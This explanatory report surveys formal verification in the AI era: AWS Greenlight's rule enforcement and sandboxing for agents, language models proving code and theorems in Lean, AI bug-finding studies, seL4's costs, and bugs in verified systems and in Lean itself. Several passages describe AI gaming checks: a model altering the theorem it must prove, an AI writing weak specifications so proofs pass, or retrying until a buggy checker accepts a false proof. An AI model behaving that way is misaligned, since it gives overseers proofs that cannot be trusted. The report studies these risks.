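Rules about text usually require judgement, which a solver can't supply. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) therefore gives up formal guarantees. Its system breaks a written policy into narrow questions for small language models and combines the answers with ordinary code. A stronger model reads the policy and labels difficult new cases, and the system uses those labels to improve the questions and the code. The system can handle rules such as when to hand a conversation to a person, but any of the small models' answers may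 be wrong.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS launched Greenlight, which extends the gateway approach, in preview on 1 December 2026. A language model can draft Greenlight's rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls, so an administrator doesn't have to think of each one. Greenlight can also enforce the rules in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that contains the agent and controls its access to the network as well as to tools, which should close some of the routes around a gateway.

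Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes a process in which Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination until the team allows it. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to check for conflicting rules and for ways to reach resources outside the agent's approved access. For example, an agent might have no access to payroll records but be allowed to run a reporting tool that reads them. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. The rules run outside the agent, which can't change them. Later, Greenlight can propose updates based on what the agent has done, and the team decides whether to approve them.

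Replaying recorded calls is a good way to find rules that would stop legitimate work, but it does little to test the rules against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Basing rules on an agent's past behaviour is also risky. If agents have been giving refunds that the company never intended, Greenlight might draft a rule that permits them.

Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, uses chess to explain the proof in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each tool is like a piece with fixed moves, and the company adds a rule such as "never leave a passenger stranded". The rule is proved if the solver finds no sequence of moves that breaks it. The rules of chess specify exactly what every move does, but an airline would have to define "stranded" and describe how each tool changes a booking. If the airline specified that a passenger always keeps the old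 seat until a new one is confirmed, but the real booking system sometimes released it early, the passenger could be stranded even though the proof was valid.

Most of the companies AWS names haven't deployed Greenlight. ITWeb lists 16 that are "looking to use" it, including Delta Air Lines, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Delta plans to check that its agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics wants to check mortgage agents against thousands of rules from lenders and government agencies. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Presidio, Accenture, PwC and several others have started using Greenlight, but Presidio's vice president described the company's work with the early preview as "experimenting". None of these companies seems to have published results from an agent that Greenlight controls, and AWS hadn't published prices at launch, according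 to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*.

### Small errors over many steps

At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. The calculation is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368,

or about 37%, the figure that Lichtenberg gives. It assumes that every step has the same chance of failing regardless of what happened before, and that a single error ruins the task.

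Real errors often come in clusters. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 50 and gets 5% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 49. Its average error rate is still 0.1% (5% divided by 50), yet it completes 98% of its tasks without an error. An agent that makes exactly one mistake in every 1,000-step task has the same error rate but never completes a task without an error. Agents can also notice a mistake and correct it. Small error rates do matter over long tasks, as Garman says, but the error rate alone doesn't determine how many tasks succeed.

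Greenlight wouldn't necessarily raise that number either. An AWS director told Millward that the product gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". But an agent can follow every rule and still make mistakes, such as refunding the wrong customer's order for an amount within the limit. LeanGuard enforced all its rules on τ²-bench, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks with it than without it.

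According to ITWeb, Garman's broadest claim is that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That can't be true of the whole product, because a language model translates the company's documents into rules and may misinterpret them.

Bice was more careful in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*). He said that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several, said AI safety had no miracle solution, and described the safety of agents as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers. In separate security guidance, AWS tells companies to supplement ordinary tests of AI components with behavioural testing, simulated attacks and continuous monitoring.

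According to AWS's announcement, writing rules takes minutes or hours. When Computertrends asked how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules for agents, Bice declined to give a general estimate. A company's legal and finance teams may have contradictory requirements. Greenlight can help find the contradiction, but people have to decide which requirement to change.

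## AI systems that write code, proofs and bug reports

When a language model translates a company's rules into logic, a person has to read the result to check that it is right. Proofs can be checked without a human reader, because a proof assistant's kernel rejects a faulty proof whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote it. Even a model that usually fails can therefore be useful, since a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power.

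### Proposing, checking and repairing

AI systems that produce verified code usually work in a loop:

1. A person or a model writes a specification.
2. A model writes the code, unless it already exists.
3. The model writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. The checker accepts the proof or returns an error message, which may include the exact statement that remains unproved.
5. The model revises the proof, or the code if the code is wrong, and goes back to step 4.

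Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a Rust function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit number, or returns 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit in 32 bits. The code moves one digit at a time from the end of one number, "cur", to the end of another, "res". For 123, it goes through these states:

| cur | res |
|---|---|
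| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The proof needs an invariant for this loop. Claude Opus 5.5 found one: moving the remaining digits of cur to res always gives the expected answer. In the third row, for example, moving the 1 turns 32 into 321. When cur reaches 0, no digits are left to move, so res is the answer. The model wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes, and Lean accepted the model's third submission.

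Lean's kernel catches faulty proofs, but the system also has to stop the model from changing the theorem it was asked to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues reject a submission if the theorem differs from the original by even one byte, or if the proof uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The axiom check rules out "sorry", a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a verifier's error messages help a model write proofs. On a sample of 200 programming problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of the programs correct on its first attempt and 20.5% when it had ten separate attempts at each. It proved 48.5% when it could revise a failed proof up to ten times using the error messages.

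### Mathematical proofs in days

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's then-new coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a person as its "project manager". Newer models need much less help. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians began putting it into Lean, which they expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

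Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies so each agent can see what to prove next. The finished proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The agents produced about six billion tokens (pieces of text) to write it. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prioritise. For comparison, the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

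Some theorems take far less computing power to formalize. Anthropic also reports that agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in Lean in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The agents in both projects had a human proof to follow and a short statement that mathematicians already agreed on. Anthropic could use a program to confirm that its theorem matched Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. New software usually has no such agreed statement.

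### From theorems to programs

Clark Barrett, the solver researcher at Stanford, has co-founded a company called &Truth to apply these methods to software. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that the techniques behind the recent mathematical proofs also work for programs. Metz adds that someone must first write a specification of how the program should behave.

VeriContest, a benchmark Xie and colleagues published in May 2026, tests each part of the job separately. It has 1,006 problems from programming competitions, with solutions in Rust and specifications for Verus, an SMT-based verifier. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results of the ten models tested.

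| Task | Solved by GPT-5.5 on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from a description | 6.8% |

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first and proved 1,146 of them. Opus proved the rest, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

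The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Opus could revise its proofs and run Lean any number of times between official checks. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, so both newer models and repeated checking seem to have contributed to the difference. The Verus answers were public by then and may have been in Opus's training data, but nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

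These results show that writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle for short programs with a good specification. The median VeriContest program has only 33 lines. *P³* (2026), which introduces a benchmark drawn from real software libraries, reports that most benchmarks of this kind also use single functions. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company verifies customers' code, don't yet know how well their results will carry over to that work, for which they have to write the specifications from scratch.

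AI can also help maintain old proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, returns to memory-copying code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. He had written it in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The code hadn't changed, but the latest prover searched differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take several days. After some discussion of strategy, an AI agent finished it in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. The agent then simplified the proof, which allowed the prover's time limit to be cut from 600 seconds to 120.

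AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and this was a favourable case because the code already contained detailed explanations of why it was correct. But the need to repair proofs is common. Amazon's authorization team lost up to 14 days on some releases while engineers repaired Dafny proofs, and an agent that could do this overnight would make verified code much easier to change.

Some larger projects avoid writing a specification from scratch. Anthropic and the company Theorem started with fuzz tests, which specify which part of a library to run and what kind of input to give it. Claude turned each test into a precise statement that no permitted input can make the code fail. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, and the proof assistant Rocq checked about 180 million lines of proof. The work also exposed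 bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in an image decoder that took an input of nearly 64 megabytes to trigger.

The proofs apply to compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors in a simulated Linux environment. The specifications are also narrow. For example, an image decoder could meet a requirement not to crash and still produce the wrong image.

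### Requirements analysis in Kiro

AWS's AI coding tool, Kiro, looks for contradictions in a program's requirements before anyone writes the code. According to *How AWS Uses a 1960s Logic Engine to Catch Software Requirements Bugs*, a language model first rewrites vague requirements as precise, testable ones. Kiro then translates these into logic, and an SMT solver checks the result.

Suppose a shop's program must delete all of a customer's records on request and keep every invoice for seven years. If a customer with a one-year-old invoice asks for deletion, the program can't follow both rules. A solver that checks only whether the rules can ever hold together will miss this conflict, because they do hold together for a customer who never asks for deletion. The solver has to look for a situation in which no action satisfies both rules. The shop can then decide which rule takes priority, which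 takes far less work than changing a finished program.

The solver won't detect a missing requirement, such as protecting the records with a password. The language model may also introduce an error when it rewrites a requirement, the same weakness as in Bedrock's translation of business rules. CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection* reports that millions of developers used Kiro in 2026, but that figure covers the whole product, not the number of errors this feature has caught.

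### Project C2

Project C2, which AWS announced on 30 November 2026, looks for bugs in existing code. A developer provides a link to the code and a sentence or two about the kind of bug to look for. In Marc Brooker's account, summarised in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*, an AI agent then writes a formal description of what the code should do and tries to check the code against it. If this suggests a bug, the agent writes a test that demonstrates it and then proposes a fix.

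After the DynamoDB outage of 2025, Amazon's engineers used an AI assistant in a similar way, to write a TLA+ model and compare it with the production code. C2 appears to offer that kind of investigation as a service. AWS has used it on Aurora, DynamoDB and EC2, and says C2 found about 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems. Some of these bugs could lose or corrupt data. C2 is available only to selected customers so far.

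A test that reproduces a bug is good evidence because the software's maintainers can run it themselves. The total of 800 bugs is harder to interpret without knowing how many were serious, how many the maintainers already knew about and how much the search cost. AWS also told CNA that C2 is "finding things that the LLM models are not finding". Anthropic published a relevant comparison in December 2026, but it didn't include C2.

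### Anthropic's comparison of bug-finding methods

Anthropic's researchers studied logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. These rules are often implicit, so the model may have to work them out from the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the four methods they tested:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about possible bugs and tries them out.
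- In informal correctness proofs, the model argues that the code obeys its rules, without a proof checker. A step that doesn't work may reveal a bug.
- In fuzzing, the model assists a fuzzing tool.
- In symbolic execution, a tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to a given result.

The test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the faulty code without the fix. It had three runs for each bug and method, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input gave different results before and after the fix. In half of the trials, the researchers also gave the model the rule the code was meant to follow.

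| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

In the symbolic execution trial with the rule, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Fuzzing is badly suited to logic bugs because many of them produce a wrong answer without a crash. A fuzzer may also stop exploring a promising path too early. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives the example of an image-decoding bug that begins with a mismatched number of colour channels. The mismatch causes no immediate failure, so the fuzzer doesn't explore further and never reaches the crash.

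The researchers also had nine models review code without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement could come from memorization. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024.

Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model. Mythos 5.2 found five of these and ten of the other 12. Memory may have helped it with the 12, but they may also have been easier, since Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 and still found four of the 12 and only one of the nine. The rise from one to five on the unfamiliar bugs suggests that newer models are better at finding bugs even without memory of them.

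The tests also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the same projects, counted after a language model had checked the findings and removed duplicates. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127.

In separate work on current software, code review found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let it run unverified firmware, and one in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer. Informal proofs exposed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs, known as eBPF programs, can safely run in the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. One Rust bug let the compiler accept supposedly safe code that used memory after the program had released it. Amazon's isolation engine and Microsoft's SymCrypt both rely on the assumption that this compiler is correct.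 These bugs don't show that either system is faulty, but they do show that such assumptions can be wrong.

### What the rule was worth

Telling the model which rule to check nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found and raised the figure for informal proofs from 8 to 21. This is strong evidence that a specification is useful even when no solver uses it. Anthropic's researchers likewise consider it a continuing challenge to form the right hypothesis from source code alone.

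However, an ordinary specification would probably help less. The researchers gave the model the one rule they knew the code broke, which also narrowed the model's search. A full specification might have hundreds of rules, and the code may obey nearly all of them.

The comparison gives some support to C2's approach, because C2 also begins by writing down what the code should do. But C2's agent has to infer most of that description, so it is closer to the trials without the rule. If the agent copies a mistake from the code into the description, the code will match the description and the bug will go unnoticed.

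The comparison also shows that adding a formal tool doesn't automatically improve on a model that reads the code. C2 may still be better at finding the bugs it mainly targets, those in timing, concurrency and distributed systems. Model checkers have long been good at exploring different orders of events. Anthropic's 21 bugs, by contrast, came from a database library and libraries for images and compression. A proper test of AWS's claim would run C2 and a plain language model on the same code with the same budget, and AWS doesn't seem to have published one.

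### More reports than people can review

Finding bugs faster is only useful if someone can check and fix them. By May 2026, an earlier Anthropic project with Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these, probably not a random sample, and confirmed 1,726 (about 91%). Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight.

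The model was much worse at judging how serious the bugs were. It rated eight of 27 published vulnerabilities as critical, but only one kept that rating after review. Maintainers rated one of the others as low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A flaw's severity often depends on how people set up the software, which the source code may not reveal. C2's reproducible tests should help maintainers confirm that a bug is real, but they don't show how urgent it is or whether the proposed fix is right.

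### Who checks the specification

A kernel can't check whether a specification describes what people want. One VeriContest problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The original specification didn't require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted the meaningless answer [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete specifications like this one by running them on deliberately wrong answers. Human experts had already reviewed the specifications and missed these gaps.

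The risk grows when one AI system writes the specification, the code and the proof. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a system that learns to get proofs accepted may start to write weak specifications. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, says that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or mistakes by users. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found flaws afterwards.

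Ilya Sergey, &Truth's chief scientist, is more optimistic and compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge. His colleague Chuyue Sun previously worked on an AI tool that completed a verification project on the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three people five months. If both projects proved the same things, the saving is remarkable, but it doesn't resolve Andronick and Klein's concern, because proving the wrong property faster doesn't make the proof more useful.

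Checking that a specification rejects known wrong answers is one of the better remedies, because it can expose a missing requirement without relying on a reader to notice it, but someone has to know which answers are wrong. Another option is to derive the specification from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a Rocq program and generates a theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. This works well for translation, where the new program should behave like the old one, but the specification preserves the old program's mistakes.

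People can also concentrate on the specification and leave the kernel to check the proof. zkSecurity shows a specification for an instruction that adds two 256-bit numbers and removes one item from a stack. Its author explains the specification in a few words, then describes the 20 lines of Lean proof below it as cryptic code that is there only to pass the kernel's check. The author suspects that reading such proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

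Reading the specification is much harder for a large system. Anthropic and its partners built FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. They used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the team doesn't promise that the versions of the protocol in the paper, in Lean and in the running code all agree. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, and the team has released an interactive viewer to help.

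## What verification costs and which errors remain in verified systems

AI has made many proofs much less work to write, but the fullest public account of what a large verified system costs predates that change. It covers seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers verified with Isabelle/HOL in 2009. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code.

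Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the team spent 2.2 person-years designing, writing and testing the kernel and 20.5 person-years on the proof. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The total cost was roughly $3 million, or $362 per line of code.

Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel like seL4 would take eight person-years, including the proof, and called this only twice the effort of ordinary software. The comparison uses a standard formula that predicts four person-years for writing such a kernel without a proof. The team wrote seL4 in 2.2 person-years, so the proof would more than triple the effort.

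Most of the work of verifying the seL4 kernel went into invariants. The team first proved that a detailed design, written in the programming language Haskell, matched an abstract specification, and then that the C code matched the design. The first proof took eight person-years, about 80% of it spent on invariants, and the second took less than three. Language models can now find the invariant for a short loop in minutes, but every operation in the kernel must preserve seL4's invariants.

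Testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the design, but even these could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for 0.

Other verified code needs far less proof than seL4. Amazon's authorization engine has about four lines of specification and proof for each line of code, partly because Dafny's solver fills in small steps that seL4's team wrote by hand. A finished proof can also reduce the work needed for the next one. Because seL4's code matches its abstract specification, the team could prove integrity, an important security property, about the specification alone. That took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for a direct proof about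 the code.

### The cost of a change

When the code changes, the proof may have to change too. Klein and colleagues found that the effort this took depended on both the amount of code changed and the number of invariants affected.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
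| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities are single-use permissions for answering a message. Adding them took a lot of work because the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. But the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code.

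Proofs can also break when only the tools change, as Ochem found with his SPARK code, but AI agents may greatly reduce the work of repairing them.

Code can also diverge from a correct design, as it did before the DynamoDB outage of October 2025. Cryspen tries to prevent this in its cryptographic libraries by rerunning the proofs before it accepts any change.

### Proofs that look like unit tests

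Few companies would spend 20 person-years on a program of this size, but they can reduce the work by proving less about it. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes a project on AWS C Common, a library used by many other AWS programs. One verification engineer and two interns checked 171 functions in 24 weeks, or two to three per person each week. They proved that the functions use memory safely and avoid errors such as division by zero, but not that the functions always return the right answer.

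The team used CBMC, a model checker for C that replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and turns the program into a SAT formula. A solver then looks for an input that violates one of the checks. CBMC also checks that no run needs more iterations of a loop than there are copies. For some functions, the team had to limit the size of the data so that the solver could finish.

Each proof looks like the unit tests most developers already write, but it calls the function with every value that meets the precondition instead of a few particular values. The team wrote the preconditions and postconditions in C, inside the library, so they also run as checks during ordinary tests.

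The project exposed 83 bugs, and the team fixed all of them:

- 57 involved null pointers.
- 10 were integer overflows, including the only two that the team rated as high severity.
- 11 were functional errors.
- 5 were other memory errors.

One of the overflows could occur when a program created a list. Suppose a program on a 32-bit machine needs room for 2³⁰ + 1 items of four bytes each. These items take 2³² + 4 bytes, but the multiplication wraps around to 4, so the list gets room for only one item.

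New members of the verification team learned to write good proofs within weeks. One proved 1,500 lines of operating-system code in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert took two months to prove 700 lines of firmware. The programs were different, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

The verification team wrote the proofs, while the library's developers reviewed them and added 89 contracts to their own code. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three AWS teams have written over 800 memory-safety proofs themselves. Chong and colleagues left open who would maintain such proofs after the verification experts moved to other projects.

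### Whether verified code is faster

Byron Cook's claim that verified code is often faster and easier to change rests on three AWS examples. Two of them are the authorization engine and the index that S3 uses to find files. A formal specification of the index helped engineers track down a bug they couldn't explain. According to AWS, the engineers now release improvements to the index every one or two months, instead of about once a quarter.

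The third example, RSA encryption, shows most clearly how a proof can help. RSA multiplies numbers that are hundreds of digits long. A processor handles them in pieces, often of 64 bits, and carries from one piece to the next, as in long multiplication on paper. Engineers can speed this up by reordering steps and removing unnecessary ones.

If an engineer removes the step that handles the carry after the program adds 1 to a 64-bit piece of a large number, the result is wrong only when that piece already holds its largest value, 2⁶⁴ − 1. A test with random values would hit that case about once in 18 quintillion tries, but a proof covers every case. Engineers can therefore try an aggressive optimisation and find out whether it is correct. Before AWS used proofs, reviewing such changes often took months.

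Brooker and Desai report a gain of up to 94% for RSA on Graviton2, so a server handling 1,000 operations a second could handle as many as 1,940. The gain comes entirely from optimising the code, which would run just as fast without a proof.

Verification can also slow code down. Before verification, seL4's fastest route for passing a message took 224 processor cycles. The proof exposed errors in rare cases, and the checks that fixed them raised the figure to 259. Later optimisations reduced it to 227, but the team's best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each further gain was less likely to justify the work.

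Companies also choose which projects to describe and have little reason to publicise failures. Klein and colleagues mention that the Verisoft-XT project set out to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V but eventually abandoned the proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison in which similar teams build the same system with and without proofs. Jones (2017) argues in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The industrial record doesn't show which technique does.

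### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

There is better evidence about the errors that remain after verification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers.

| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
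| Network communication | 5 | Chapar applied a duplicated message twice, so an old value could replace a newer one |
| Disk operations | 3 | Verdi removed its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk |
| Limits on memory or message size | 3 | A Verdi server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
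| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how this layer behaves. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers' copies consistent, although they looked specifically for such bugs during more than eight months of work.

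The crash in the table happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing entry, and with enough entries it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover memory use.

IronFleet's servers ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require them to. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. After that change, a duplicated request to withdraw $100 could have withdrawn $200. IronFleet's developers confirmed this gap in the specification but didn't consider it a bug, and they added a comment to explain it.

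The faulty build tool was more serious. IronFleet shipped with mismatched libraries that crashed the prover, and after the crash the build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The developers fixed both problems.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because those systems have many more features and users. Even so, the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked on the parts they covered.

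A study of 11 C compilers found a similar pattern. It uncovered more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. But according to the study, as quoted on seL4's website, CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs (those in the stage between reading the source code and producing machine code) found in all the other compilers. After about six years of processor time, the researchers' tests could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

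seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional error in its verified code since 2009. During that time they have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, as well as in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

### The dispute over libcrux

In early 2026, Kobeissi and Cryspen argued over libcrux, and partly over what counts as "verified code". A week after Kobeissi published his first five vulnerabilities, Cryspen said it knew of no bugs in verified code. In the same reply, Cryspen's co-founder, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, took the blame for one bug in an unverified part, which his tests had missed because his machines never ran that code. He also said that the developers of the older HACL\* library had twice found errors in its specifications in nine years of use.

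Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", disputed the statement about verified code and accused the company of blocking Symbolic Software's GitHub account and rejecting working fixes. Symbolic Software (2026) then reported three more problems, in libcrux's version of the digital-signature scheme ML-DSA. Cryspen fixed two in March.

The third was a false axiom about how certain processor instructions multiply numbers. Proof tools accept axioms without checking them, and a false one can make anything provable. If an axiom states that 2 × 3 = 5, ordinary arithmetic gives 6 = 5. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying both sides by any number then "proves" that the number is zero. The multiplication code may still be correct, but a proof that relies on the false axiom doesn't establish that.

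Even if Cryspen's statement is true of the code that runs, it could give customers too much confidence, because the specifications and proofs also contained errors. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library. The two projects managed these failures differently, including in how clearly they documented what the proofs covered.

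### False proofs that Lean accepted

Errors can also occur in the proof checker. On 25 July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, the sequence is 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted a false proof. Three days later a researcher traced the problem to a bug in the kernel. The bug can be exploited without extra axioms or "sorry" placeholders, so the usual checks for an unfinished proof wouldn't reveal it.

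In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a Lean bug that made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers included a fix in the first test release of version 4.34.

Neither bug shows that any of the serious proofs in Lean is wrong. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a bug, and rechecking it with a corrected checker would show whether it did. The risk is greater when the proof comes from an attacker, or from an AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Independent checkers still help, but the Collatz case shows that two of them can accept the same false proof.

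### Why adoption is slow

Brooker and Desai say the main barriers to adopting formal methods are the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise. They add that many tools remain academic and hard to use, and that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. Experienced engineers are often unfamiliar with simpler methods too, such as property-based testing.

Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* notes that developers know what their code should do but often lack the time to write specifications and may not know the languages for them. Verification experts know the languages but may need a long time to learn how someone else's code should behave. Chong and colleagues therefore put the specifications in C and had developers review them.

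Brooker and Desai expect language models to help developers write models and specifications. Their view comes from experience at one company, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common these barriers are elsewhere or how many teams have tried and abandoned formal methods.

Most figures on industrial use come from the companies that built the tools. seL4's cost figures also come from its developers, although they published unflattering numbers as well as good ones. Outsiders could find the bugs in IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar, libcrux and Lean because the code was public. For closed systems such as Amazon's authorization engine, an absence of published errors is much weaker evidence of correctness, because few people outside the company have been able to examine the code.
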